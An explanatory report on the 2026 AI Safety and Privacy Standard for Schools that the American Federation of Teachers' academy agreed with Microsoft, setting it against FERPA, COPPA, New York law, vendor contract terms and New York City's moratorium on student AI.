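# The American Federation of Teachers' AI safety and privacy standard for schools

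## What was agreed, and the rules on student data before it

The AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard) is a contract that sets rules for artificial intelligence products in US schools. Its first parties are Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training body that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union, leads. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed the 31-page text on 7 September 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, reported their announcement in New York on 9 September, alongside Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) has ten principles, in brief:

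1. Providers, meaning the companies that sign, may not train AI models on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety and security.
2. Providers may collect only the data that the product needs.
3. The district and its students own the data, and providers may not sell it or use it for advertising.
4. People review what AI decides, and providers may not offer students AI companions.
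5. Providers hold or seek independent certifications, report breaches within 72 hours, and can lose their place in the Standard if they leave violations unfixed.
6. Providers protect the data with encryption, access controls and yearly outside testing.
7. Providers give families plain-language guides to the products.
8. Products must be accessible and fair to all students, and providers fund an independent study of how they perform.
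9. Districts control new features and can leave with their data.
10. The bans on training and sale outlast the contract permanently.

The Standard is a contract, not a law, and no regulator is responsible for enforcing it. It binds only the companies that sign, and a school district can enforce it only once the district's own agreement with the company includes its terms. Microsoft promised in a fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, to let every US district add the terms to its agreement from 1 November 2026. The signatories also agreed that existing law, and any stronger term a district already has, stays in force. How much a district gains therefore depends on the protections it already had under federal law, often a state statute, and any earlier agreement with the company.

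### FERPA and the "school official"

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, is the main federal law on student records. It applies to schools and education agencies that receive money from US Department of Education programmes, according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. An education record is any record, in any medium, that directly relates to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains. A report card is an education record, and a saved log of what a named pupil typed into the district's AI tutor probably is too.

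A school normally needs a parent's signed and dated consent before it gives an outsider identifiable information from such a record, under the rule reproduced in EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*. A large district cannot collect a signature from every family for every app, so vendors usually receive the information under an exception for "school officials". The U.S. Department of Education's page *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists teachers, registrars, accountants and attorneys as ordinary examples. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) also lets a school treat a contractor, such as a cloud company, as a school official on three conditions. The contractor must do a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees, and the school must directly control how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor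 must also follow FERPA's limits on use and redisclosure, which restrict it to the purpose for which the school supplied the information.

The Department added contractors to the rule in 2008, through a Federal Register notice, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). It did not want the exception to defeat the consent requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* quotes its reasoning that outside providers qualify because they are "acting for" the school, "not selling products and services". That distinction is hard to apply to software that thousands of districts buy off the shelf. In practice, the contract simply states that the provider is a school official. Northshore School District (2024), in Washington State, agreed with Microsoft to treat the company as a school official under the district's direct control. Nobody in Northshore supervises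 Microsoft's engineers, so the district controls only what the contract lets it demand.

Families cannot sue to enforce FERPA. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). A former student who had planned to teach in Washington's public schools sued after a university employee told state certification officials about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him damages, partly under FERPA, but the Court threw out the FERPA part by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Congress had written FERPA as a condition on federal money, addressed to the Secretary of Education and concerned with a school's "policy or practice". Congress had not given individual students a right they could enforce under section 1983, the federal civil rights statute on which the student relied. Families can still complain to the Department of Education, which can in principle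 withhold funds from the school. A vendor that improperly passes records on can lose access to them for at least five years, but FERPA does not provide for fining the vendor or awarding damages to the child.

Weingarten cited the limits of existing law as a reason for using a contract. "HIPAA and FERPA never envisioned the advent of AI," she said in the AFT's announcement. (HIPAA is the federal health privacy law, and it mostly leaves school records to FERPA.) Axios' *AI's student privacy test* (2025) had similarly argued a year earlier that privacy rules had not caught up with AI in classrooms. Weingarten's remark is true as history, but the question of what FERPA covers needs to be broken into parts.

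FERPA's definitions do not depend on the technology. A pupil's prompts, or an AI tool's assessment of her writing, are very probably education records if they identify her and the vendor stores them for the school. On the ordinary reading of the purpose limit, a vendor that received these records to run a tutoring tool would break the rule by training a general-purpose model on them for its own benefit. This is an inference, because FERPA has no clause on model training.

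FERPA still has gaps. Once a school or vendor removes everything that could identify a student, the law no longer applies to the remaining data, and a developer may train on it. FERPA also doesn't cover what a student tells a consumer chatbot at home, or a teacher's prompts and lesson plans unless they contain information about students. It does not require vendors to tell families about a breach, and it does not regulate how a product behaves, such as whether a chatbot may pose as a child's friend. Weingarten's case is stronger on these gaps and on weak enforcement than on the age of the statute.

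### COPPA and parental consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), from 1998, instead regulates companies directly. Online services aimed at children under 13, and services that know a user is under 13, must get verifiable parental consent before they collect the child's personal information. "Verifiable" means that the company must take reasonable steps to check that a parent is giving the consent, for instance through a signed form or a payment card transaction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. COPPA doesn't protect children once they turn 13, so it leaves out high school students and many middle school students.

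The FTC has long accepted that a school may consent to the collection of children's data in the parents' place, provided that the company uses the data only for the school's educational purpose. This permission comes from FTC guidance, not the COPPA rule itself. In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Edmodo, a classroom platform, alleging that it had used children's data for advertising, which school consent could not cover, and had pushed its own legal duties onto schools and teachers. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay.

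In 2024 the FTC proposed writing school consent into the rule, but it left this out of the amendments it published in April 2025, citing the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA. The amendments took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Companies must now get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. They also need a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. Biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, now count as personal information.

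Gioino wrote that COPPA "doesn't address how AI models are trained". This is true of the statute but too strong for the amended rule. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing children's data to third parties to train AI is not integral to a service and so needs separate consent. The position is less clear for a company that trains its own models on data it already holds. If the company relies on a school's consent, the ban on using the data for other commercial purposes should rule this out, but that ban, like the commentary, is guidance.

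### A strict state law: New York Education Law 2-d

State laws vary widely, and New York's is among the stricter ones. The legislature passed Education Law 2-d in 2014, after parents fought a plan to put student records into inBloom, a shared national database. The state's detailed regulations followed in 2020. Vendors that receive identifiable student data from a New York school may not sell it or use it for any commercial or marketing purpose, which the regulations define to include using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". That definition easily covers training an AI tutor on students' essays, though it was not written with language models in mind.

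Vendors must also encrypt the data, follow a recognised federal cybersecurity framework, and tell the school about a breach within seven calendar days of discovering it. Each district must publish a parents' bill of rights and a summary of what each vendor will do with the data and what happens to it when the contract ends.

The AFT announced the Standard as filling "the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules governing artificial intelligence in schools". That claim is defensible if it means rules written specifically for AI, but New York, the UFT's home state, already has a law that binds AI companies holding student data, Education Law 2-d. The law still leaves gaps that a contract can fill. For teachers, it protects only performance-review data, so it does not cover their chat histories. Its financial penalties are small for a large company, with a maximum of $1,000 for a first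 improper disclosure. The stronger deterrent is that the state's chief privacy officer can bar a vendor from student data for up to five years.

### Controllers, processors and data privacy agreements

American school contracts now use two terms from European data protection law. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into an AI tool licensed by the district to get feedback, the district is the controller because it chose the tool, decided what teachers may use it for, and set how long the company keeps the essay. The company is the processor. If the pupil pastes the same essay into a personal account with a consumer chatbot at home, the chatbot's company is the controller because it decides what happens to the essay.

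Whether a provider is a controller or a processor determines who handles COPPA compliance. Under the Standard, a controller must obtain parental consent where the law requires it. If the provider is a processor, the district must either obtain the consent or choose which products to switch off. Microsoft describes itself in the addenda as a processor and a "school-authorized service provider", and it leaves notice and consent to the school. A district that adopts the Standard with Microsoft can therefore expect to handle both.

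A data privacy agreement is the contract in which a district gives a processor its instructions. It normally accompanies the purchase contract and covers what data the processor receives, what it may do with the data, how it must secure the data, and when it must delete the data. Acadience Learning's *Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2026) with Delta County School District in Colorado opens, as is typical, by listing FERPA and COPPA as the laws both sides must follow.

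Negotiating a separate agreement for every app is slow, and small districts have little leverage. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of school systems, state bodies and vendors, therefore publishes a model, the National Data Privacy Agreement, which gave districts ready-made privacy terms before the Standard existed. Its first version, from 2020, limits the vendor to using student data to provide the service, bars targeted advertising and the sale of student data, and requires notice within 72 hours of confirming a breach. It also lets the vendor use de-identified data to develop its own educational products, which leaves the same gap as FERPA. A vendor that signs with one district can add a "general offer", which lets any other district in the state accept the same terms by signing.

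The purpose clause in Northshore's 2024 contract with Microsoft follows the model's wording. But another district's signed agreement in the Consortium's public registry uses Microsoft's own standard terms, in the February 2025 edition (Microsoft, 2025).

### What Microsoft and Anthropic had already promised

Those standard terms matter because they apply to every customer, whether or not the customer negotiates. Microsoft's promises are mainly in its Data Protection Addendum, cited here in the April edition (Microsoft, 2025), and its Product Terms. The general part of the Product Terms, *For Online Services*, had a clause on AI training by August 2026.

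Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and later became the second company to sign the Standard, had separate terms for schools. These were the *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), in effect from 14 July, and the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*. Its help page, *Claude for Teachers*, explains both in plainer language.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training of generative AI foundation models on customer data, except on the customer's documented instructions | No training of models on what users enter or what Claude produces |
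| Advertising | No advertising or user profiling, except on the customer's documented instructions | No sale of student data; the help page adds no advertising, marketing or student profiles |
| Deletion after the contract | 90 days for the customer to retrieve its data, then deletion within another 90 | Within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and combating harmful use |
| Breach notice | "Promptly and without undue delay" | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware |

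Both companies' written terms already largely included the main promise of September 2026, that student data will not train AI. Microsoft's terms were looser. The training clause covers only "generative AI foundation models", the large general models on which products run, so it does not by itself stop the company from improving a smaller or more specialised model. The addendum bars using customer data for market research aimed at new products, but it lets Microsoft use that data for "enhancing user productivity, reliability, efficacy, quality, and security", which it counts as part of providing the service.

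Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the addendum also does not cover Bing, even when it is used inside another product. The company's general privacy statement applies instead. The same terms allow Microsoft to store the data of a US school on Office 365 Education anywhere in North America or the European Union, unless the school buys an add-on.

A district that uses the standard addendum relies on terms that Microsoft writes and revises, and Microsoft revised them again between the April 2025 edition and the Standard. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Microsoft cut the notice it gives customers before a new AI subcontractor gains access to their data from six months to 30 days. A customer's terms stay fixed for the length of its subscription, but new features can come with new terms, and at renewal the customer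 takes whatever edition is current.

Anthropic's promises were stricter on training, deletion and breach notice, but they covered a smaller product, Claude for Teachers, which has no student accounts. It is free to verified K-12 educators until 30 July 2028. A teacher can sign up without the district, and then becomes the data controller. Anthropic advises teachers to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to make decisions about student data. This is sensible, but it depends on each teacher reading the help page.

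Anthropic can change the K-12 terms on 30 days' notice. For public schools and districts, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), in effect from 28 August, delays material changes until renewal unless a change in the law requires them. It also applies the law of the customer's state and removes mandatory arbitration where that law forbids it. The addendum does not change the cap on damages. For most claims, and as far as the law allows, a customer can recover no more than $100 or the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, so the limit for a district on the free plan is $100.

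## How the union came to seek a contract, 2024 to early September 2026

The AFT began by issuing advice. In 2024 a task force of educators drew up guardrails for classroom AI, which the AFT announced under six "core values": the safety and privacy of students and staff, human contact as the main way of learning, teachers' authority over educational decisions, fairness, democracy, and responsible, balanced use of technology. In March 2025 the second version, AFT's *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025), added three more: empowering students to be responsible and innovative, sharing responsibility among everyone involved, and keeping the use of technology environmentally sustainable.

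None of the nine bound a company, because the AFT had written them for schools. Under the first value, a district's technology staff should check each product against privacy law before students use it, and keep checking afterwards. Teachers or technology staff should go through a new site's terms and conditions with students. Under the third, teachers should select the tools, and schools should avoid depending too heavily on one provider. Companies had nothing to sign, and much of the text would have been hard to put into a purchase contract anyway. For example, the AFT wanted student privacy to come first "even if it means sacrificing some potential educational opportunities". That is a reasonable priority for a school board, but a court would have little basis for using it to judge a vendor.

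The union considered who could make rules binding. In her foreword to the 2025 version, Weingarten wrote that the federal administration had indicated it would not regulate AI, and that teachers could hope for clear guidance only from state and local governments. The new version also had a section on collective bargaining, the usual way for a union to turn a demand into an obligation. Some local unions were already trying this. The AFT's first AI grants, more than $200,000 across 11 districts, included money for Cincinnati teachers to develop policy for their labour contract, and the St. Paul teachers' union in Minnesota later got AI language into its own. However, a labour contract binds the district as an employer, so it might stop a principal from using software to rate teachers but can't stop the software company from keeping the data.

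### The Academy and its funders

By then the AFT was also working with the companies. Microsoft had partnered in late 2023 with the AFL-CIO, the federation of US unions to which the AFT belongs, and Weingarten met Brad Smith that year. The AFT and Microsoft held a conference for about 200 educators in Chicago in August 2024. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," Weingarten told Jocelyn Gecker of the Associated Press. Her reason, as reported in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025), was that nobody else with money was offering to help. Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist and AFT member, came up with the idea for a training academy and later joined its board.

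The AFT, the UFT, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Academy on 8 July 2025. It would have $23 million in funding over five years, and its first site would be at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan. Weingarten compared it to the training centres that the carpenters' union runs with employers, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). The goal was to train 400,000 educators by 2030, about a tenth of the country's teachers.

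The AFT's announcement gave the total but not each company's share. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) says the company is contributing $10 million over five years, of which $8 million is cash and $2 million is engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. The other two figures come from press reports. CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI* reports $12.5 million from Microsoft and, citing an AFT spokesperson, $500,000 from Anthropic for the first year. Gecker reports the same amounts and says Microsoft's covers five years.

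These amounts add up to exactly $23 million, so the five-year total seems to include only one year of money from Anthropic, and $2 million of the total is not cash. The total comes to about $57 for each teacher the Academy hopes to train, before the cost of any buildings. Microsoft's grant was a small sum for the company, which counted it as part of a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and free tools.

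The National Academy for AI Instruction tells members that the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging". Gecker reported that educators design and lead the sessions, that the sessions include tools from several companies, and that the union owns the materials. The National Education Association, the larger of the two national teachers' unions, set similar terms when it accepted $325,000 from Microsoft.

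Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works as described. At a workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, although Google had not funded the Academy. In May 2026 Weingarten said that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She is not a neutral witness, and some critics see the funding itself as a conflict of interest, but she also criticised the same companies on other grounds that day.

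The union controlled the curriculum but not the products. In July 2025 it told members who worried about data that privacy was "non-negotiable" and that its partners knew it was watching. AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* mentions "advocating for strong protections" but no specific term that a company had accepted. The National Academy for AI Instruction later told teachers that the guardrails "ensure" that every tool it promotes meets strict privacy standards. The guardrails are advice to schools, so they can't ensure this. The Academy could decline to promote a tool, but it had no right to inspect what the company did with the data.

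Weingarten later described data protection as part of the plan for the Academy. In a September 2026 interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*, she said the union had needed to assure parents and teachers that data would be safe. The 2025 announcement contained no data terms, so if data protection was a condition from the start, the union took the companies' money before securing that protection.

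### Pressure for a pause, and the ten-point plan

In the spring of 2026 other groups called for pauses in schools' use of AI, not just better terms. On 16 April Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, published a call for a five-year pause on all generative AI products that pupils use themselves, from preschool to the end of high school. Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) counts 120 organisations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada among the signatories. The same day, campaigners rallied at New York's City Hall with a petition for a two-year moratorium in the city's schools. The petition had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Class Size Matters, a New York advocacy group.

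Fairplay's full statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), listed privacy first among the harms. The signatories argued that AI products can build intimate profiles of students from their conversations, use those profiles to keep students on the device for longer, and train models on students' data, which may be illegal without consent. They wrote that some schools had introduced the products without telling parents, and that some parents who tried to opt out were refused or faced retaliation. As an example of training on children's data, they said that the maker of Amira, a reading tutor that listens to pupils read aloud, was collecting pupils' voice data to train its models.

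Most of the signatories' other complaints were about learning and development. They said that chatbots do children's thinking for them, mislead them, weaken their relationships with teachers, and in some cases have encouraged self-harm. A privacy contract does little about most of these problems. The signatories also set five conditions for letting products back in, including that a product "demonstrate absolute safety". No classroom product could do that, so a pause on these terms would be hard to end.

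The AFT moved some way towards the call for a general pause but didn't join it. On 27 May Weingarten gave a speech at the National Press Club in Washington and published a ten-point plan. Her most specific demands were about younger children. She wanted no screens up to second grade, even for online tests, unless there was a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs. She wanted no student-facing AI in elementary school, and a teacher's supervision whenever older students used it. She would also ban "social companion" chatbots for younger teenagers. The plan's own page, AFT's *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On* (2026), applies the ban "through age 16", but the press release, AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*, applies it to those under 16.

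Three of the remaining points were familiar union aims: adequate public funding for schools, attention to the well-being of students and families, and a solid grounding in literacy, numeracy and civics. Weingarten also called for more project-based learning and for protecting teachers' intellectual property and academic freedom. She wanted a research consortium not funded by the technology industry, and a "tech tax" on large technology companies to help pay for the harm AI does to workers and families. Point seven was a new "gold standard" for safety and privacy that providers would have to meet to work in schools.

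In *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, Sparks (2026) presented the plan as a turn against student AI by a union that had wanted a "seat at the table" a year before. That is fair as far as students are concerned. Weingarten said she was not asking for a ban on AI "or a bonfire of Chromebooks", and the Academy kept training teachers. But the plan also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independently of AI companies, which is odd because those companies fund the union's own training.

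Nearly all of the plan depended on legislatures or school boards, but the AFT could negotiate the gold standard directly with companies it already worked with. Those talks were under way by May, and Weingarten said they were going slowly. She said the companies had not fully signed on to the Academy's standards for safety, privacy and data security because that would mean changing their products.

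If she was right, the harder demands were probably those that need engineering work, such as removing companion features, limiting what a product stores about a pupil, or letting a district switch off a new feature. The promise not to train on student data was probably not the main obstacle, since Microsoft and Anthropic had already put versions of it in their terms. This is a guess based on the text Microsoft eventually signed, but it would explain why companies that had already made such promises took so long.

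### Claude for Teachers

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026, during these talks. The product was for adults only, and Fairplay had pointed out in April that Anthropic's terms already barred anyone under 18. Anthropic promised not to train models on teachers' data and said it would align its protection of student data with FERPA. It also said it was working with the AFT to "align our terms and privacy practices with gold standards they're developing". Nobody outside the talks could check this last promise, because the standards were unfinished.

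The weakness was that teachers could sign up without their districts. Suppose a teacher uploads her class roster with everyone's test scores to get help sorting students into reading groups. That roster is very probably an education record, and a teacher who signed up alone has no district agreement to make Anthropic a "school official" under FERPA. The upload could therefore breach FERPA even if Anthropic kept all its promises, which covered how it would handle the data but could not authorize the teacher to share it.

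Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded student work might still violate FERPA without additional district approval, because the work could identify a student (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). This seems to show only that the launch had left unclear who could authorise such uploads. Sparks treats it as a sign that AI companies are sometimes unsure what data their tools collect, but it was always obvious that teachers would paste in student work, since marking and feedback are among the first things they would want help with.

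The remedy is for the district to make the agreement, which it could do from 28 August under Anthropic's public-sector terms. A district that signs up can decide which records its teachers may enter and hold the company to written terms. If a teacher opens her own free account, the district may not know she is using the product.

Claude for Teachers also shows why the AFT wanted signed agreements. Anthropic funded the Academy, was in talks with the union, and had fairly strict terms by industry standards. But its commitment to the gold standards was only a statement of intent, which it could revise or drop, and it had not signed anything firmer when Microsoft did in September. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," Weingarten said when Microsoft signed, though her own union's guardrails were not legally enforceable either.

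### New York and Los Angeles limit student use

On 2 September 2026, a week before Microsoft and the AFT announced the Standard, the union's home city, New York, restricted the products that the Standard covers. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The details below come from the school system's policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. "2-K" is the city's programme for two-year-olds.

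| Grades | Student-facing generative AI in 2026–27 | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | None |
| 3 to 5 | None | At most 30 minutes a day (recommended) |
| 6 to 8 | None | At most 45 minutes a day (recommended) |
| 9 to 12 | Career courses and five pilots, under a teacher's supervision | Sparing use, with no set limit |

The policy has three main exceptions. In every grade, it exempts assistive technology that a student receives under an Individualized Education Program or a 504 plan, which set out a school's legal duties to a student with a disability. Students with disabilities and those still learning English may also keep other tools they need, for example to communicate. High school students in career courses may use AI tools that the work requires. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade.

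The pilots are limited to 50,000 high school students, in no more than five classes per school, and each student can join only one. The tools are Quill for close reading, Edia for maths, Brisk Teaching and Playlab for activities that teachers set up, and Intel AI-Ready Schools for semester-long projects. Weekly use ranges from about 15 minutes for Quill to one class period for Intel's programme. Mamdani said that none of them was a chatbot and that the city was not bringing in "ChatGPT, Claude or anything similar". Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what its risks are.

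Teachers may keep using AI for lesson planning and administrative work if the tool has passed the city's privacy and security review. They may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about a student's placement, promotion or graduation. The review checks vendors against New York's Education Law 2-d, but it does not yet assess bias or whether a product helps students learn.

New York also used its power as a customer. Mamdani said that the city would remove or disable the AI in more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to use. When a reporter asked about products with large citywide contracts, Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said that the AI in Amira and in products from the publisher HMH would be turned off, and that schools would stop using any product whose AI could not be switched off (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To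 Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). A district with 2,000 students has more to gain from terms that somebody else has negotiated, because it mostly can't make that threat to a vendor the way a system with roughly 900,000 students can.

New York City went further than the AFT had in May. Both wanted no screens up to second grade, but the city's ban on student-facing AI runs through middle school, while the union had asked for one only in elementary school. The city's ban on AI companions also has no upper age limit. The moratorium lasts only one school year, however, and a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials, union partners and others is to recommend in April 2027 what should follow.

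*Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) reported that Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, had also restricted student use of AI for a year while it studied how to use the technology. The two largest potential users of the Standard had therefore both limited student AI before any district could adopt it. None of New York's five pilot tools is a Microsoft product, so for the 2026–27 school year the Standard could protect mainly what teachers and other staff enter there, plus whatever students do with Microsoft's AI in career courses.

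Michael Mulgrew, whose union represents those teachers, supported both measures. At the time of the Microsoft announcement, he called student privacy "a grave concern" that the new terms began to address. He still backed the moratorium and wanted teachers with AI training to start going through the materials "before we ever think about lifting" it.

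## The September 2026 text: which products and data it covers

The Standard's promises all depend on which data and products it covers. It defines protected data broadly but covered products much more narrowly. On an ordinary reading, the product definition leaves out general software such as Word, even when a student uses the AI inside it.

### Student Data and Covered Data

Student Data is any information directly related to an identifiable student. The National Academy for AI Instruction lists names, ID numbers, grades, disciplinary records, prompts typed into a covered product, AI outputs tied to a student, behavioural patterns, device identifiers, location, audio, images and metadata. The list also includes memory files, meaning anything a product saves about a user for later sessions. In doubtful cases, the company must treat the information as Student Data.

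Unlike FERPA, the Standard covers information even if no one keeps it as a record. If a pupil asks an AI tutor for help and the company saves nothing, there may be no education record under FERPA, but the exchange is still Student Data under the Standard while the company is processing it.

Covered Data is Student Data plus anything that teachers, administrators or the district own or generate when they use a covered product. It doesn't have to identify anyone. If a teacher plans a unit on the French Revolution with an AI lesson planner, the plan is Covered Data, even though neither FERPA nor New York's Education Law 2-d protects it. This is a clear gain for the union's own members.

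A pupil's prompt that identifies nobody, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, probably counts too. The third principle assigns every prompt, response and file to the district and its students, which would make the prompt data "belonging to" the district.

### Telemetry Data

Covered Data excludes Telemetry Data, which is technical and operational data from the use or running of a covered product. The definition gives no examples, but typical ones would be crash reports, response times and counts of how often people open a feature. The company must first de-identify the data so that nobody could reasonably link it to an individual student or educator, or use it to identify or describe one.

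A company may connect telemetry to a particular district only for security, reliability, debugging, capacity planning, monitoring the service's health and overall performance, and "product improvements". It may not use telemetry to train generative models, profile students, personalise AI outputs for an individual student, advertise, market, infer behaviour, or build profiles of individual users.

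"Product improvements" is the loosest of the permitted purposes. Microsoft may not use Covered Data for product development, so telemetry is the main information it can take from schools to improve its products. It could learn that a quiz tool loads slowly on old laptops, and fix it. It could probably also learn that most users give up at the third question, and redesign the quiz. The second use begins to look like "behavioral inference", which the definition forbids but does not explain.

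The limit on training is also narrower for telemetry. The Standard's general training ban covers any AI model, but the telemetry definition mentions only generative ones. A company could therefore apparently use telemetry to train a harmless model, such as one that forecasts demand on its servers, but also any other non-generative model that stayed within the limits on profiling and marketing.

Several other protections also apply only to Covered Data. The district does not own telemetry and cannot order its deletion, and the company does not have to store it in North America or the European Union. The ban on selling Covered Data does not cover telemetry either, although the restrictions on marketing and on linking telemetry to a district would limit what a buyer could receive. The clause on exporting data, however, gives some telemetry as an example of Covered Data that a company may leave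 out of an export, which looks like a drafting error.

Removing details from a log entry can change its category. Suppose a product records that the read-aloud tool failed at 14:05 on laptop 4471 at a named middle school. The school knows which pupil has that laptop, so the entry is Student Data. If the company deletes the laptop number and the school's name and keeps only the district and the hour, the entry is probably telemetry. But if only one pupil in a tiny district uses read-aloud, the shortened entry still identifies that pupil, so it remains Student Data.

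### Can anonymous data be traced back to a student?

Researchers have found that removing names often does not make data anonymous. Sparks reported on studies in which AI models re-identified people by cross-referencing background facts, writing styles and other clues in supposedly anonymous data.

She illustrated the risk with an imagined class. One teacher uploads her reading interventions, including one for pupils with a type of dyslexia. A pupil's essay, which shows signs of the same disability, describes a family fight on holiday in Maine. Another teacher asks the AI to help write a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Even if none of the three contains a name, together they could reveal the child's identity, disability and parents' divorce.

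Sparks gave no study designs or success rates, and she noted that none of the research had used student data. Her account shows that the danger is real, but not how often such an attempt would succeed against a school's records.

The example also concerns prose, which the Standard does not treat as telemetry, even with the writer's name removed. The training ban expressly covers de-identified data, and the research supports that choice. If a language model can work out who wrote an essay, the looser rules for de-identified data in FERPA and the National Data Privacy Agreement protect students less than they seem to.

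The research is much weaker evidence about telemetry, because a table of loading times contains no writing style or personal details. Telemetry carries more ordinary risks. A feature may have so few users in a district that a count identifies them, or an error report may copy part of the prompt that caused the crash. A careful company would catch both problems, but the Standard prescribes no method for de-identifying telemetry and gives districts no specific right to inspect the data.

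Districts can argue that data someone could reasonably link to a student is not telemetry, whatever the company calls it, because the definition requires de-identification. The full protections would then apply. What counts as "reasonably" may also change as AI models get better at re-identifying students. A log that was anonymous in 2026 might not be in 2029, and the text leaves unclear whether a company has to check again.

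### What counts as a covered product

The Standard's term for a covered product is an "AI Provider Educational Product". A service or feature has to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses generative AI to produce its outputs.
- The company designed and marketed it primarily for students, educators and administrators.
- People use it by logging in, under an agreement between the school body and the company.

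The definition excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance. The exclusion applies even when a school licenses them, unless the company designed them primarily for education.

The condition about generative AI leaves out older kinds of prediction software. A program that only calculates each pupil's risk of dropping out would not be covered, though it could affect the pupil more than a chatbot would. The login condition leaves out consumer accounts, so the Standard does not apply when a pupil uses a public chatbot on a school laptop without signing in through the school. Nor does it apply to an account that a teacher opens without her district, the situation that caused confusion over Claude for Teachers.

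The exclusion of cloud products affects tools from other companies, because many software firms rent computing power and AI models from a large provider and build their own products on top. If a small firm built a maths tutor on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft's signature would not make the tutor a covered product, and the district would need terms from the small firm. Sparks listed Khanmigo, an AI tutor, and PowerSchool, a student records system, as examples of third-party vendors whose data processing the agreement covers. That is right only where such a vendor works as Microsoft's contractor or subprocessor, because the definition of a provider includes those but not every company whose software a school uses.

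Unlike a list of product names, a definition can cover products that do not exist yet. Microsoft (2026) announced a "new wave" of AI tools for teaching and learning in June, less than three months before it signed, so a fixed list would soon have been out of date. With a definition, though, districts have to work out for themselves what is covered.

### Applying the test to Microsoft's products

Microsoft's presentation of a product is evidence of whom it designed and marketed the product for. Microsoft describes its new AI tools for schools, including Teach, as "purpose-built for education". Its *ai in education* page promotes both classroom tools and general ones to schools. The answers in the last column are interpretations of the definition, not decisions by Microsoft or the AFT, and they assume people sign in under a school agreement.

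| Product | What it does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Zone | Interactive lessons, with a live view of students' activity for the teacher | Very probably |
| Reading Coach | Generates stories that adapt to a pupil's reading level | Very probably |
| Study and Learn | Gives students explanations, flashcards and quizzes | Probably |
| Teach | Helps teachers prepare lessons, inside the Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Probably |
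| Speaker Coach | Gives students feedback on public speaking | Probably |
| Teams for Education | School communication, with AI that drafts rubrics and reading passages | Doubtful: perhaps the drafting features, but not the messaging |
| Copilot Notebooks | An AI workspace built around the user's own materials, which Microsoft pitches to students | Doubtful |
| Copilot Chat | A general chatbot, included with Microsoft 365 | Doubtful, but probably not |
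| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A general AI assistant for office work | No, apart from school features such as Teach |
| Word, Outlook, PowerPoint, ordinary Teams, Azure | General office, communication and cloud software | No |

Speaker Coach is listed as probable because an addendum to the Standard exempts it and a related tool, Speaker Progress, from the list of prohibited data practices. Microsoft would not have needed an exemption for tools it thought were outside the agreement.

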